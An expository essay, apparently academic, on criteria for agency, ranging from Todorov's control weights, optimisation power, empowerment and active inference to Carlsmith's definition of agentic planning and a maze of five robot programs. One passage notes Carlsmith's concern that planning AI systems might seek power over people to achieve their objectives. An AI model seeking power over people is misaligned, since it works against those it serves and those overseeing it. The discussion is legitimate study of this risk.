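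A chance of 0.12 does not show that the driver planned, either. Todorov describes a method called Z learning, in which a system stores an estimate of each state's weight and adjusts it after every move. After moving from *s* to *s′*, it shifts its estimate for *s* part of the way towards exp(−*q(s)*) times its estimate for *s′*. After enough undirected trips, the stored weight for road *A* settles near 0.05. The driver can then use this weight at the junction without thinking about the toll.

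### When two parties weight the same futures

Suppose a second party, such as a passenger, also influences which road the driver takes. The passenger likes the view from *A* and assigns it a cost of 0, compared with 2 for *B*. The simplest way to combine the two parties' preferences is to add their costs, which multiplies their weights. Road *A* then has a combined weight of exp(−3) × exp(0) = exp(−3), and road *B* has exp(−1) × exp(−2) = exp(−3), so the odds are even.

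The undirected dynamics would also produce even odds, so an observer who counted cars at the junction could not tell whether there were two evenly matched parties or none.

Adding the costs is a modelling choice. One could instead suppose that the driver and passenger toss a coin each day to decide who steers. If the passenger favoured *A* by 4 rather than 2, adding the costs would give *A* a probability of 0.88. Under the coin toss, *A* would have a probability of 0.12 on the driver's days and 0.98 on the passenger's, which averages 0.55. The right model depends on how the two influence the car.

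Adding costs also assumes that neither party responds to the other. If they do, the contest is strategic and belongs to game theory. *Linearly Solvable Markov Games*, by Dvijotham and Todorov, studies the case in which one party's loss is always the other's gain. They mainly wanted controllers that would withstand the worst possible disturbances, so they treated the disturbance as an opponent. If *v* is the expected cost to come, the controller's best weights are exp(−*v*) and the opponent's are exp(*v*). An opponent who wanted the driver to pay as much as possible would use weights of exp(3) for *A* and exp(1) for *B*, while hers would be exp(−3) for *A* and exp(−1) for *B*. The two weights on each option multiply to 1, so they cancel and leave the undirected dynamics.

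Most rivalries are less symmetrical, and in some, another party's aims determine what an agent can reach. In the essay *Agency*, two commuters, Carol and Dan, illustrate this with the last parking space. Carol wants the space, but Dan is closer, so she can have it only if he doesn't want it too. Her car, her skill and the road are the same either way. From Carol's point of view, Dan is part of the undirected dynamics, so his aim can give the future she wants a probability of zero, which no weight she puts on that future can raise.

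If Carol and Dan are equally close to the space, her best choice depends on what he will do. Suppose the penalty for either of them is 1 for walking from a car park further away, 0 for winning the space, and 3 for losing a race for it, because the loser has to turn back. Racing against Dan gives Carol an average penalty of 1.5, so she should go to the car park if he races and take the space if he doesn't. No fixed weight on the space gives her the right answer in both cases. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither person would gain by changing only their own. Here, one of them may race while the other goes to the car park, or each may race with probability 2/3.

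*Agency* uses equilibria of this kind to score a whole society. For every combination of goals that its members might have, it multiplies their chances of success at equilibrium, then adds up the products. Multiplying the chances is correct only if the successes are independent, so it gives the wrong result for rivals. If both commuters want the parking space and each has an even chance of getting it, the product is 1/4, although they can never both succeed.

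### Why weights alone do not identify agents

The following derivation is not in any of these papers, though it uses Todorov's formula. Take any undirected dynamics *p* and any changed dynamics *u*, as long as *u* does not make possible what *p* rules out. For each pair of states, define

*w(s, s′) = u(s′|s) / p(s′|s).*

Multiplying *p* by these weights gives back *u*. If the weights may vary with the starting state, one can therefore describe any one-step change as a weighting of futures. The stone that changed a leaf's probability of passing to the left from 0.5 to 0.7 has a weight of 1.4 for the left and 0.6 for the right, as does anything else with the same raw causal influence.

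Todorov's weights are more restricted, because *z(s′)* depends only on the future state and not on where the system starts. Suppose leaves from the left bank pass a stone on the left seven times in ten, and leaves from the right bank do so four times in ten. Without the stone, leaves from either bank would go left or right equally often. The weights for left and right would then have to be in the ratio 7:3 for leaves from the left bank and 4:6 for leaves from the right bank, so no single pair of weights works for both. In a system with ten states and every move possible, it takes 90 independent numbers to specify *u* but only 9 to specify the ratios between the weights. Weights of this kind therefore can't produce most changes to the dynamics.

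But a particle drifting downhill meets it. Picture a grain of dust on an even slope in water, where collisions with water molecules keep knocking it one step up or down. On level ground both directions would be equally likely. On the slope, say, it moves down three times out of four. Give each height *n*, counted in steps from the bottom, the weight

*z(n) = 3^(−n/2).*

From height 5, moving down to 4 has weight 1/9 and moving up to 6 has weight 1/27, which gives the required odds of three to one. The odds are the same from any height. The grain's energy is proportional to its height, so the local energy of each position sets its weight.

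One can even work out what the grain's costs would be. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) infer costs from behaviour by turning the equation for *z* around:

*q(s) = ln[Σ p(s′|s) z(s′) / z(s)].*

For the grain, this gives 0.14 at every height above the bottom. The grain moves exactly as an ideal controller would if it had to reach the bottom, with a penalty of 0.14 for each step on the way, plus the usual penalty for steering.

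The formula yields only one set of costs for the grain, but this does not show that the grain has any. In ordinary models of choice, many different costs can explain the same behaviour. Dvijotham and Todorov remove this ambiguity by fixing both the undirected dynamics and the penalty for steering away from them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) similarly show, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, that if an agent gets a bonus for acting unpredictably, an observer who sees it act in sufficiently different environments can recover its rewards up to a constant. Both results assume that the behaviour is the best way of pursuing something, so they cannot be evidence that it is.

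An engineer would object that gravity belongs in the undirected dynamics, which is where Dvijotham and Todorov put it, along with forces from springs and dampers, when they model moving bodies. The grain's weights are then all equal, so it does not steer. This is the sensible way to model a grain, but as with the stone, it works only if the modeller already knows what counts as steering. If a modeller put the workings of Ann's brain into the undirected dynamics, her weights would all be equal too.

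Todorov's ideal controller weights each state by everything that may follow it, whereas the grain's weights depend only on local energy. On an even slope the two agree, because local energy happens to rise with distance from the bottom. If someone dug a deep hollow halfway down, the grain would tend to get stuck in it, while the controller would exert the control needed to climb out. Similarly, a particle at the driver's junction, with energies of 0 at *A* and 1 at *B* in suitable units, would go to *A* with probability 0.73 whatever lay beyond. This suggests testing for the difference by changing the distant consequences and seeing whether the behaviour changes, since the weights in a single unchanging setting do not reveal it.

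Tsiokos's test excludes the grain, as it did the stone, because it has only one feasible policy. Tsiokos confirmed this kind of result with an exact calculation for a system that moves but has a single action, finding that the system had zero bits of control over its future at one, two and three steps ahead. But the calculation requires a list of the system's actions, which an observer who knows only *p* and *u* doesn't have.

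### Optimisation power in bits

A related proposal measures how far a system steers the world towards what it prefers. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with an ordering of all possible outcomes from worst to best. One finds the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened. The optimisation power is then

*log₂(1 / share),*

which is the number of times one would have to halve the full set of outcomes to get down to that share. Out of eight equally likely outcomes, the best scores 3 bits, the second best 2 bits and the worst 0. In *Optimization*, an earlier essay, Yudkowsky gives 20 bits as the power needed to hit a target that is one in a million.

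This measure is closely related to Todorov's price. If chance alone would produce a result at least this good with probability *P*, the lowest price for guaranteeing such a result is ln(1/*P*), which is the optimisation power in natural logarithms instead of bits. For guaranteeing road *B*, the price is ln 2, or 1 bit.

The result depends on how one counts the outcomes. *How to measure optimisation power* raised this problem early on, noting that the meaning of "a million random tries" is unclear. In Ann's room, for example, only one of the six states her actions could lead to was warm and fresh, which gives log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits. Counting every combination of window, key and door gives eight states, two of them warm and fresh, for a score of 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) suggests using the probability that the result would have come about by default. If a warm, fresh room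 had one chance in 1,024 with Ann asleep, she scores 10 bits for achieving it. A commenter on that essay objected that finding this default distribution is most of the problem. The distribution has to account for, say, a taco being harder to get in a desert than in Berkeley.

The measure also can't give a number without a preference ordering. Ann's best outcome scored 2.6 bits among her six reachable states. Suppose Ben likes a cold, fresh room best and a warm, fresh one second. Three of the six states are then at least as good as the one Ann brought about, so the same event scores 1 bit. It would score 0 for someone who liked a warm, fresh room least. Even the grain of dust has optimisation power under an ordering in which lower positions rank higher. It scores 10 bits if it comes to rest at the lowest of 1,024 equally likely positions.

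An ordering doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, so avoiding the driver's toll scores 1 bit whether the toll is 3 or 300. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by measuring how much more each outcome is worth than the worst one. But adding a disaster that has no chance of happening can then push the score as close to zero as one likes. The measure also ignores effort. As a commenter pointed out, pressing a button that brings about your ideal world scores far more than pressing the one next to it to get a taco, though both take the same effort.

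The ordering must also be consistent. In evolution, one gene variant may displace another, which displaces a third, which displaces the original. Yudkowsky does not count such a cycle as optimisation. A reader of *Optimization* replied that some cycles are sensible. If a jailer offers a prisoner a choice of food, water or a good book every few hours, the prisoner will not choose the same thing each time. The cycle disappears once the description of the state includes how hungry and thirsty the prisoner is.

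When the preference ordering is unknown, Yudkowsky proposes inferring it from part of the evidence and using it to predict the rest. Some preference will fit any behaviour, even a planet's orbit, so he requires an inferred preference to account for more bits of optimisation than it takes to specify. For example, if 30 coin tosses produce a random-looking sequence, an ordering that puts exactly this sequence first gives it 30 bits of optimisation power, but specifying the sequence also takes about 30 bits, so there is no net gain. By contrast, it takes few words to say that the chess computer Deep Blue is trying to win, and this predicts the result of a game much better than anyone can predict its moves.

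An explanation without goals also takes precedence if it is simpler. If a coin always lands heads, we can describe that without giving the coin a goal. The same reasoning excludes the grain of dust, because a slope and some random collisions explain its path. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this makes the criterion depend on what the observer knows and can compute. A powerful enough mind could predict people by modelling their brains as moving parts, so it would not need to describe them as optimising anything.

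## The view that agency begins below planning

Some philosophers and biologists hold that a system can steer without comparing futures. They attribute minimal agency to things that regulate themselves and act on their surroundings but do not plan, such as bacteria. On most versions of this view, an agent differs from a stone in how it keeps itself going and what it has at stake. An observer could then recognise steering without first finding a search like Ann's.

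### The spider and the paramecium

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compares two spiders. One walks along the ground. The other's legs make the same movements because a boy is pulling strings he tied to them. Only the first spider is doing anything. People show a similar contrast between raising an arm and having it jerk in a spasm. A person who sneezes or thrashes about in a seizure is also usually passive. The teaching slides *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* quote Frankfurt's conclusion that the two contrasts "are the same". If so, deliberation cannot be what makes a movement an action, because spiders do not deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the walking spider directly controls its legs and that the movements have a purpose for the spider.

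Frankfurt explains the contrast in terms of guidance. A driver whose car is coasting downhill may be happy with its speed and direction and never touch the controls. She is still guiding the car, because she would step in if it went off course. Some useful movements happen without the creature's guidance. Your pupils widen in the dark, which helps you see, but a mechanism in your eyes controls this, not you.

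A thermostat also corrects deviations, so readiness to correct is not enough. The example of the pupils suggests that the correction must come from the whole creature, not just a part of it. Burge (2009) develops this idea in *Primitive agency and natural norms*. He attributes primitive agency even to organisms that may not perceive or represent anything, such as a paramecium, a single cell that swims by coordinating the beating of its hairs. For Burge, the behaviour must belong to the whole organism and come from its central behavioural capacities, so digestion does not count. But it is hard to say what makes a capacity "central" in a cell without a nervous system.

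The philosopher Fermín Fulda argues that if agency requires cognition, bacteria must be either mere automata or thinkers, and that neither description fits. He considers them too adaptive to be automata, but they cannot respond to reasons in the open-ended way that thinkers can. He therefore defines agency as a capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for action that surroundings offer. Someone who reserves the word "agent" for planners could accept this account of bacteria and call what they do "adaptive behaviour". Defending a threshold below planning therefore requires a criterion that explains why adaptive behaviour differs in kind from what thermostats and stones do.

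### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, proposed such a criterion. It has three conditions.

The first condition is individuality, which means that the system must mark itself off from its surroundings by its own activity. A cell does this by producing the membrane that encloses it, whereas a desk, lamp and computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. The system must be a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down in isolation. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that the boundary can't depend on an observer, because we would then need a second observer to explain what made the first one an individual, and so on without end.

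The second condition is asymmetry. A system and its environment always affect each other, but the agent must sometimes change the terms on which they do so. If *S* is the state of the system and *E* the state of the environment, then

*dS/dt = F(S, E)*, *dE/dt = G(S, E)* and *Δp = H(S)*.

The system and the environment play the same role in the first two equations. In the third, which applies only for a limited time, the system alters *p*, one of the conditions that govern how the two interact. For example, a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it obey the same physics on the way down, but the diver's muscles caused the change from standing to falling.

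Barandiaran and colleagues considered two simpler versions of this condition. One would require the system to supply the energy for its movements, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. The other would look for statistical evidence that changes in the system come before changes outside it, but this might miss the dive, which differs from the fall for only a split second. They admit that their own version also has a weakness, because the modeller often chooses what counts as a changed condition.

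The third condition is that the system can meet or fail a norm that comes from its own organisation. Vladimir Nesov made a similar point when he noted that planets cannot fail to follow the laws of physics. Barandiaran and colleagues also explain where the norm comes from. A cell falls apart unless its reactions continue, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad, regardless of what an observer thinks.

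The table shows how they classify four cases, followed by how their conditions apply to a thermostat and a stone.

| System | Makes itself an individual? | Changes the interaction? | Meets a norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming up a food gradient | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if this helps the cell | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
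| Kitten whose mother warms it | yes | no | yes | no |
| Thermostat | no | yes | no | no |
| Stone | no | no | no | no |

The thermostat arguably meets the second condition, since it switches the heater on and off. But a factory assembled it, its parts would last just as well if they were separated, and its owner sets the norm of 20 degrees. If its circuits failed in the cold, its continued operation would depend on keeping the room warm, but it still would not produce or repair its own parts.

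The stone in the stream changes the leaf's chances without changing how the stone itself interacts with the water. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, gives a more general reason for excluding stones and planetary systems. Chemical bonds or gravity hold them together, so they last without doing any work. A tornado comes closer to being an agent, because its circulation helps to maintain it and it has large effects on its surroundings. But it can do nothing to survive a change in the weather, whereas a bacterium can swim somewhere else when its surroundings change.

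This gives an independent way to decide what belongs in the undirected dynamics. A system steers when it changes its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help keep it going. The bacterium does this without representing any future. Barandiaran and colleagues note that it senses the gradient only as one concentration after another and has no notion of its own position in space.

Read literally, the definition is too strict, because it counts a change as adaptive only if the change contributes to maintaining the system. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* also swims towards some chemicals it cannot digest. Those swims would not count as actions, so the definition would exclude the failures that the third condition is supposed to allow. A better test is whether behaviour of that kind usually contributes to maintaining the system.

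Reflexes are another difficulty, because Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether adaptive behaviour counts as agency when it comes from a mechanism that works independently of the rest of the organism. The rat that presses its lever from habit may be such a case. But they also suggest that habits could be self-sustaining, with norms that do not derive from biological survival. Pressing the lever would then help sustain the habit, even if it did not benefit the rat.

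### Reproduction and work

In *Molecular autonomous agents*, Kauffman (2003) argues that a physical system can act on its own behalf only if it reproduces itself and performs at least one work cycle. A work cycle links a process that happens by itself to one that needs a push, and returns the system to its starting state. In an engine, for example, hot gas drives the piston out, and something else has to push it back in.

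Kauffman imagines a molecular system in which a strand of DNA six units long joins two three-unit pieces into a copy of itself. A chemical called pyrophosphate splits in two, releasing energy that drives the copying further than it would otherwise go. Light then supplies the energy to rejoin the two halves. The products of each stage regulate the next, so the two stages alternate. Chemists had already achieved the copying without the pyrophosphate cycle, and Kauffman and his colleagues wrote equations showing that the combined system would behave as described. It works only while it has a surplus of light and raw material, because at chemical equilibrium nothing can drive the cycle.

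According to Kauffman, systems like this bring "doings" into a world that otherwise contains only "happenings". Once we say that a bacterium acts on its own behalf, we can also say that food has value for it. He acknowledges that this follows from his definition, and that definitions are useful or useless rather than true or false. He therefore cannot use the definition to refute someone who prefers a higher threshold for agency.

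It also does not require the system to respond to anything its survival depends on. The molecules copy themselves and do work, but they do not seek out more DNA pieces when supplies run low, the way a bacterium seeks sugar. Kauffman later also required a boundary and an evolved ability to respond to food or poison.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv approached agency through control in *Empowerment* (2005). Empowerment is the maximum amount of information that a system's actions can carry to later states. Someone who could see only the later state would learn this much about which action the system had taken, if the system chose its actions so as to make the amount as large as possible. If *p(a)* is the probability of action *a*, and *p(s′|a)* is the probability that it leads to state *s′*, then

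*empowerment = max Σ p(a) p(s′|a) log₂[p(s′|a) / p(s′)].*

The sum runs over all actions and later states, and the maximum is over all ways of setting the probabilities *p(a)*. The term *p(s′)* is the overall probability of *s′* when the system chooses its actions with those probabilities. The formula resembles Todorov's penalty for steering, since it gives the average divergence, in bits, between the distribution of later states under one particular action and the distribution under the mixture of actions.

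Suppose a driver can turn onto road *A* or road *B*, and the car always goes where she steers. If she chooses each road half the time, every term contains log₂(1/0.5) = 1, so her empowerment is 1 bit. On an icy day, the car slides onto the wrong road one time in ten, and the sum is

*0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits.*

Her empowerment would be zero if the ice sent her down each road half the time, whatever she did. If the roads were dry and each led to another fork with two new destinations, she could reach four places in two steps, and her empowerment over those two steps would be 2 bits.

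This calculation leaves out the costs of the roads. The toll beyond road *A* made the driver less likely to choose it, but her empowerment at the junction is 1 bit with or without the toll. It would still be 1 bit if she wanted to pay the toll or never used road *A*, because empowerment measures what she can reach, regardless of what she prefers. Tsiokos makes the same distinction, noting that a system can have high empowerment and be aimless, or low empowerment and be strongly directed at a goal.

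Empowerment alone is therefore a poor definition of agency. It also gives the wrong answer if a modeller mistakes an outside influence for the system's own choice, as with the sluice gate on a timer.

### Lasting and making a difference

Tsiokos combines empowerment with a test of persistence. He uses "agenthood" to mean continuing to exist as something that can act, and "agency" to mean making a difference by acting. Some things last without controlling much, while a guided missile controls where it goes but does not last.

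To measure persistence, Tsiokos finds the largest set of safe states that the system can be guaranteed to stay in. The calculation starts with all the safe states and removes each one where the system has no action within its resources that is certain to lead to another state in the set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. For example, a robot that uses one unit of charge per metre might be five metres from its socket with four units left. It is still running, but the calculation would remove its state because it cannot get back to the socket.

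Tsiokos's finite models put a simple system on a ring of positions. It can move left or right, random events can damage it, and it has a limited budget for actions, including repairs. In one comparison, he changed only whether the effect of a move depended on a two-phase clock. With the clock, moving left and then right could lead to a different place from moving right and then left. The largest lasting set contained 64 states in both versions, but typical empowerment over two steps was 1.66 bits with the clock and 1.12 bits without it, so control can change while persistence stays the same. Over one step, empowerment was equal in both versions because a single move has no order. In another model, making the system less likely to slip when it moved raised empowerment from 0.73 to 1.34 bits.

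The evidence that control depends on persistence is weaker. When Tsiokos removed the ability to repair, the lasting set became empty and empowerment fell to zero. The same happened when he made damage frequent and repairs resource-intensive. But he sets empowerment to zero by convention whenever the lasting set is empty, so the drop in empowerment follows automatically from the empty set, and the missile would score zero however well it steered.

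A third measure tests whether a description of the system that ignores its damage stays stable over time. In one experiment, all of these descriptions were unstable without repair and none were unstable with it. But in a separate comparison of seven versions of the model, the version without repair had no unstable descriptions, while a third were unstable in the full version. So it is unclear how far repair explains this kind of stability.

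These models show that persistence and control are separate quantities, and that a system can have both without preferring anything.

### Active inference

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, adds preferences. It starts with a boundary between a system's internal states and the external states around it. The boundary consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. For a bacterium, these might be the state of its receptors and the rotation of its tails. Once the state of the boundary is known, the inside and outside carry no further information about each other.

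The system's preferred states are the ones it typically occupies while it remains the kind of thing it is. A fish is typically in water. An observer can describe a system that stays in such states as acting to avoid surprising ones. This is a very weak sense of "preferred", because even a stone has preferred states: it is typically solid and at the temperature of its surroundings. The stone has preferences much as the planet maximised a score that someone had constructed from its orbit.

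The next step is for a system to evaluate its own future actions. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues begin with assumptions about how biological agents interact with the world. They show that behaviour meeting these assumptions minimises a quantity called expected free energy. For a policy *π*, it is

*G(π) = KL[q(s|π) ‖ p(s)] + E[H(o|s)].*

The first term, risk, measures how far the states the system expects under the policy, *q(s|π)*, are from the ones it prefers, *p(s)*. The second, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about what the system would observe in the states it expects. When ambiguity is low, the system could tell from its observations which state it was in.

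Ann prefers a warm room to a cold one at five to one, so *p* = 5/6 for warm and 1/6 for cold. Suppose the room will be warm with probability 0.9 if she shuts the window and 0.1 if she leaves it open. The risk is then 0.02 for shutting it and 1.31 for leaving it open. If she can feel the temperature clearly, the ambiguity is zero, so *G* equals the risk. Active-inference models usually weight each policy by exp(−*G*), which here makes her 3.6 times as likely to shut the window as to leave it open. These preferences differ from ordinary ones because the aim is to match the preferred distribution, not to get the best state as often as possible. A policy that made the room warm for certain would therefore have a risk of 0.18, which is worse than 0.02.

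A bacterium has a boundary and preferred states, but nothing requires it to calculate *G*. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2023), by Friston and colleagues, makes a related distinction. It describes "strange" systems, whose active states do not directly influence their internal states. Such a system registers its own actions only through what it senses, so one can describe it as inferring what it is doing. Friston and colleagues associate this with apparent agency, which is a higher threshold than merely having a boundary. A system that evaluates whole sequences of actions in this way is already planning.

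### Black holes and other things with boundaries

If maintaining a boundary and staying in typical states were enough for agency, far too many things would qualify. One example is a black hole, which a forum commenter used to test definitions of agency. It has one of the sharpest boundaries in nature. According to standard theory, it also slowly evaporates, and doubling its mass makes its expected lifetime eight times as long. An observer could therefore say that it keeps itself going by taking in matter.

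A defender of the low threshold can reply that a black hole never changes how it interacts with its surroundings to preserve itself. Its mass, charge and spin fix its pull on nearby matter, and it does not search harder for matter when little is left. It therefore fails the asymmetry condition. It also has no norm of its own, because nothing in it responds to the threat of evaporation. A bacterium, by contrast, changes how it swims when it senses more or less sugar.

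The reply works, but it relies on the norm, which critics find the least natural part of the account. In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti object that definitions like that of Barandiaran and colleagues still depend on ideas such as perception and action, interpreted through norms. They propose that an agent is a system that organises information about its surroundings and uses the result in later interactions. This definition does not appeal to survival, but it allows much smaller things to count as agents. They say that a system of four electrons could have enough structure to model its environment, and that even a single electron might qualify in principle.

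Keeping the norm can also exclude a system that plans. The chess program looks many moves ahead, but it does not produce or maintain itself, and its goal of winning comes from its programmers. By the three conditions, it is no more an agent than the thermostat. Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, so a future program could qualify if its activity sustained the organisation that produced it. Someone who thinks that comparing futures makes a system an agent will still object that the conditions wrongly exclude the present chess program.

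## The view that an agent must plan, and how much planning that takes

The chess program does nothing to preserve itself, but it chooses its moves by working out where they lead. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that choosing actions this way is what makes a system an agent. On their view, a system acts for the sake of a future only if it predicts that future, compares it with others and acts on the comparison.

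The main argument is that a future event cannot affect present behaviour, but a prediction of that event can, because the prediction already exists. A bacterium swims in response to the sugar around it, not to its next meal, which has not happened yet and may never happen. The meals that its swimming leads to help explain the behaviour only indirectly, because its ancestors swam in the same way, found more food than their rivals and left more descendants. If Ann takes the key because she foresees a warm room, her foresight is part of why she gets up, even if the key then breaks in the lock.

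Someone who favours a lower threshold can reply that things often happen for the sake of a future that nobody predicts, as when a heart beats for the sake of circulation. But hardly anyone counts a heart as an agent, so the reply needs a further condition, such as Burge's requirement that the behaviour come from the whole organism.

Behaviour that looks like planning can have a simpler source. *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (Dennett, 1994) describes an experiment in which a researcher played recordings of running water to beavers, who plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Building a dam takes months and seems to have a distant aim, but the sound of water apparently sets off much of the work. The experiment isn't conclusive, since an animal that wanted quiet might also bury a loudspeaker, but it does suggest that the beavers were not thinking about the water level.

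### Carlsmith's definition

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) defines "agentic planning" as making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. The model represents which actions cause which outcomes, and the system selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by its own criteria. His typical examples are planning and taking a trip from New York to San Francisco, and working out the safest way to cut down a tree before doing it. He emphasises planning because people readily say that a microwave is "trying" to warm their food, but not that it is planning to.

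Carlsmith wanted to identify AI systems that might seek power over people because power would help them achieve their objectives. This reasoning applies only to systems that take account of what their actions lead to.

He qualifies the definition heavily. People dispute whether even humans literally choose actions by consulting a model, so he requires only that a system come close enough to doing so to justify predicting its behaviour on that basis. It need not contain an explicit scoring function or maximise expected utility. It may plan on some occasions and not on others, its objectives may change with circumstances, and it may consist entirely of parts that do not plan. It may even plan for a single action. He does not assume that an observer could easily tell whether it was planning.

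By this standard, Carlsmith includes MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, the Go program AlphaGo and, as far as he understands them, various self-driving cars. He excludes thermostats, forest fires, balls rolling downhill and robots that twitch at random. He leaves AlphaStar undecided. It carries out long and flexible strategies in the video game StarCraft, but he did not know how far it represents their long-term consequences. He was also unsure about language models like GPT-3, which might plan while producing text without the text revealing it. To qualify, a model would have to choose its output in order to promote its objectives, so writing an excellent business plan on request is not enough.

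"Close enough" is not a sharp line, and Carlsmith doesn't claim it is. Pulling a hand off a hot stove seems to be a reflex that follows a simple rule, "if hot, withdraw". But all complex thinking consists of many such simple steps, so a system that contains these rules may still be planning, depending on how the steps combine.

### Why comparison requires copying

Emily Adlam, Kelvin McQueen and Mordecai Waegell set a similar threshold in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*. They require an agent to be able to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility. They chose this concept of agency because it describes how people deliberate, and they do not present it as the only correct one.

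Their example is someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. The chance of rain is 0.8, getting wet is worth −10 to her, and the exercise is worth 5. Walking is therefore worth −5 if it rains and 5 if it does not, and its expected value is

*0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3.*

She should take the bus if she expects it to be better than that.

To compare walking with taking the bus, she has to start from the same model of the world twice, which Adlam and colleagues count as copying. If imagining the walk used up her only model, she would have none left for imagining the bus ride. Running the first calculation backwards would recover the model but erase the result. An earlier stage of copying, from her surroundings into the model, must leave the surroundings unchanged, or the model will describe something that is no longer there.

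A computer can read the same number from memory as often as it likes, so nobody usually notices this requirement. In quantum physics it matters, because copying is sometimes impossible. A simple quantum system has two basic states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩, but it can also be in a combination *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩. A measurement then gives 0 with probability *a*² and 1 with probability *b*², taking *a* and *b* to be ordinary real numbers. Suppose a machine copies both basic states correctly, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum processes are linear, which means that what the machine does to a combination follows from what it does to each part. From the combination it produces

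*a*|00⟩ + *b*|11⟩,

whereas two real copies would be

*a*²|00⟩ + *ab*|01⟩ + *ab*|10⟩ + *b*²|11⟩.

These are the same only if *a* or *b* is zero. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, measurements on two real copies disagree half the time, but measurements on the machine's two outputs always agree. So no machine can copy every unknown state, a result called the no-cloning theorem.

Imperfect copies are possible, but they get worse as the number of options grows. Physicists measure the quality of a copy by its fidelity, which is 1 for a perfect copy and averages 0.5 for a random guess. If one original is used to make *M* equally good copies, the highest possible fidelity is (2*M* + 1)/(3*M*), which is 0.83 for two copies and 0.73 for five.

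Even an unlimited supply of perfect copies would not be enough, because no quantum process can always select the better of two actions and carry it out. In one of the paper's examples, leaving a state alone gives a fidelity of 0.75 with the target, and flipping it gives 0.25. A circuit that tests both actions and acts on the results achieves only about 0.625, because it applies a mixture of the two.

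These difficulties disappear if the agent knows in advance the set of clearly distinguishable states its surroundings could be in, as it does with everyday objects. The theorem therefore excludes no animal or ordinary computer. Adlam and colleagues accept that, for these, modelling the world differs only in degree from merely mapping inputs to outputs. Their argument does show that comparing several options is a different physical task from evaluating one, since it requires using the same information more than once. But it does not settle whether agency requires comparison. To support the claim that it does, they cite, among other things, an experiment in which people had the strongest sense of agency when alternative actions led to distinct outcomes. This is evidence about how agency feels, however, and some kinds of agency may not feel like anything.

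### Five programs in one maze

A robot enters a maze in which it makes two turns. If it first turns left, it reaches a junction with a weak charging socket that gives 1 unit of charge, and both turns from there lead to dead ends. If it first turns right, it reaches a junction with no socket, where left leads to a dead end and right leads to a strong socket that gives 5 units. Engineers could give the robot any of five control programs, each of which marks a possible threshold for agency.

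| Program | What determines each turn | Charge on the first run | Case that enters here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reflex | where the light is | 5 | thermostat, bacterium |
| Cached value | results of earlier runs | 1.75 on average | rat acting from habit |
| One-step lookahead | predicted charge at the next stop | 1 | chess program limited to one move |
| Multi-step search | predicted charge along whole routes | 5 | ordinary chess program |
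| Plan held over time | a decision made earlier | 5 | person with a travel plan |

The stone and the planet do not appear in the table because they have no set of responses to select from.

**Fixed reflex.** The first program turns away from light. Lamps happen to hang on the left at the start and at the right-hand junction, so the robot turns right twice and reaches the strong socket. The best reason to draw the line here is that even simple responses can be organised around a task. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give the example of a sponge larva, which cannot plan but swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor itself. They argue that it differs fundamentally from a grain of sand tossed by a current, even if the two move in similar ways.

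The best reason to set the threshold higher is that the robot succeeds only because of where the lamps hang. The engineers matched its rule to the maze, and natural selection matched the larva's rule to its environment. Dennett calls organisms whose designs only selection can improve "Darwinian creatures". A threshold this low would also include a motion-sensitive light switch.

**Cached value.** The second program starts with a score of 0 for every turn, and the robot at first turns at random. After each run, the program updates the score of each turn the robot made, moving it halfway towards the charge the robot received. One visit to the strong socket raises the score for turning right at the start from 0 to 2.5, and a second raises it to 3.75. The score for turning left can never exceed 1. After enough random runs, the robot can take the turn with the higher score. Animals that learn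 this way try out actions and repeat the ones that worked. Dennett calls them Skinnerian creatures, after the psychologist B. F. Skinner.

At this threshold, the results of a system's own actions begin to shape what it does. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, treats this as a substantial step beyond learning that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. He uses a survey of invertebrates that lists trial-and-error learning in bees and crabs but not in spiders, although spiders can learn associations. He cautions that researchers may have missed some cases.

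But a score of 3.75 for turning right contains no information about a socket. It summarises what happened before, and the robot would have the same score if the charge had come from somewhere else. A Skinnerian creature also has to suffer its mistakes to learn from them, and as Dennett notes, an early one may kill it.

Godfrey-Smith uses an example from other researchers to show what is missing. An animal sees the wind shake a branch and some fruit fall. If it can learn only associations, it will expect fruit the next time the wind blows. If it learns by trial and error, it will start shaking branches after it happens to shake one and gets fruit. Another animal might see the wind's effect and realise that it could shake the branch itself. In an experiment with a similar structure, New Caledonian crows did not work out the equivalent action, but two-year-old children did.

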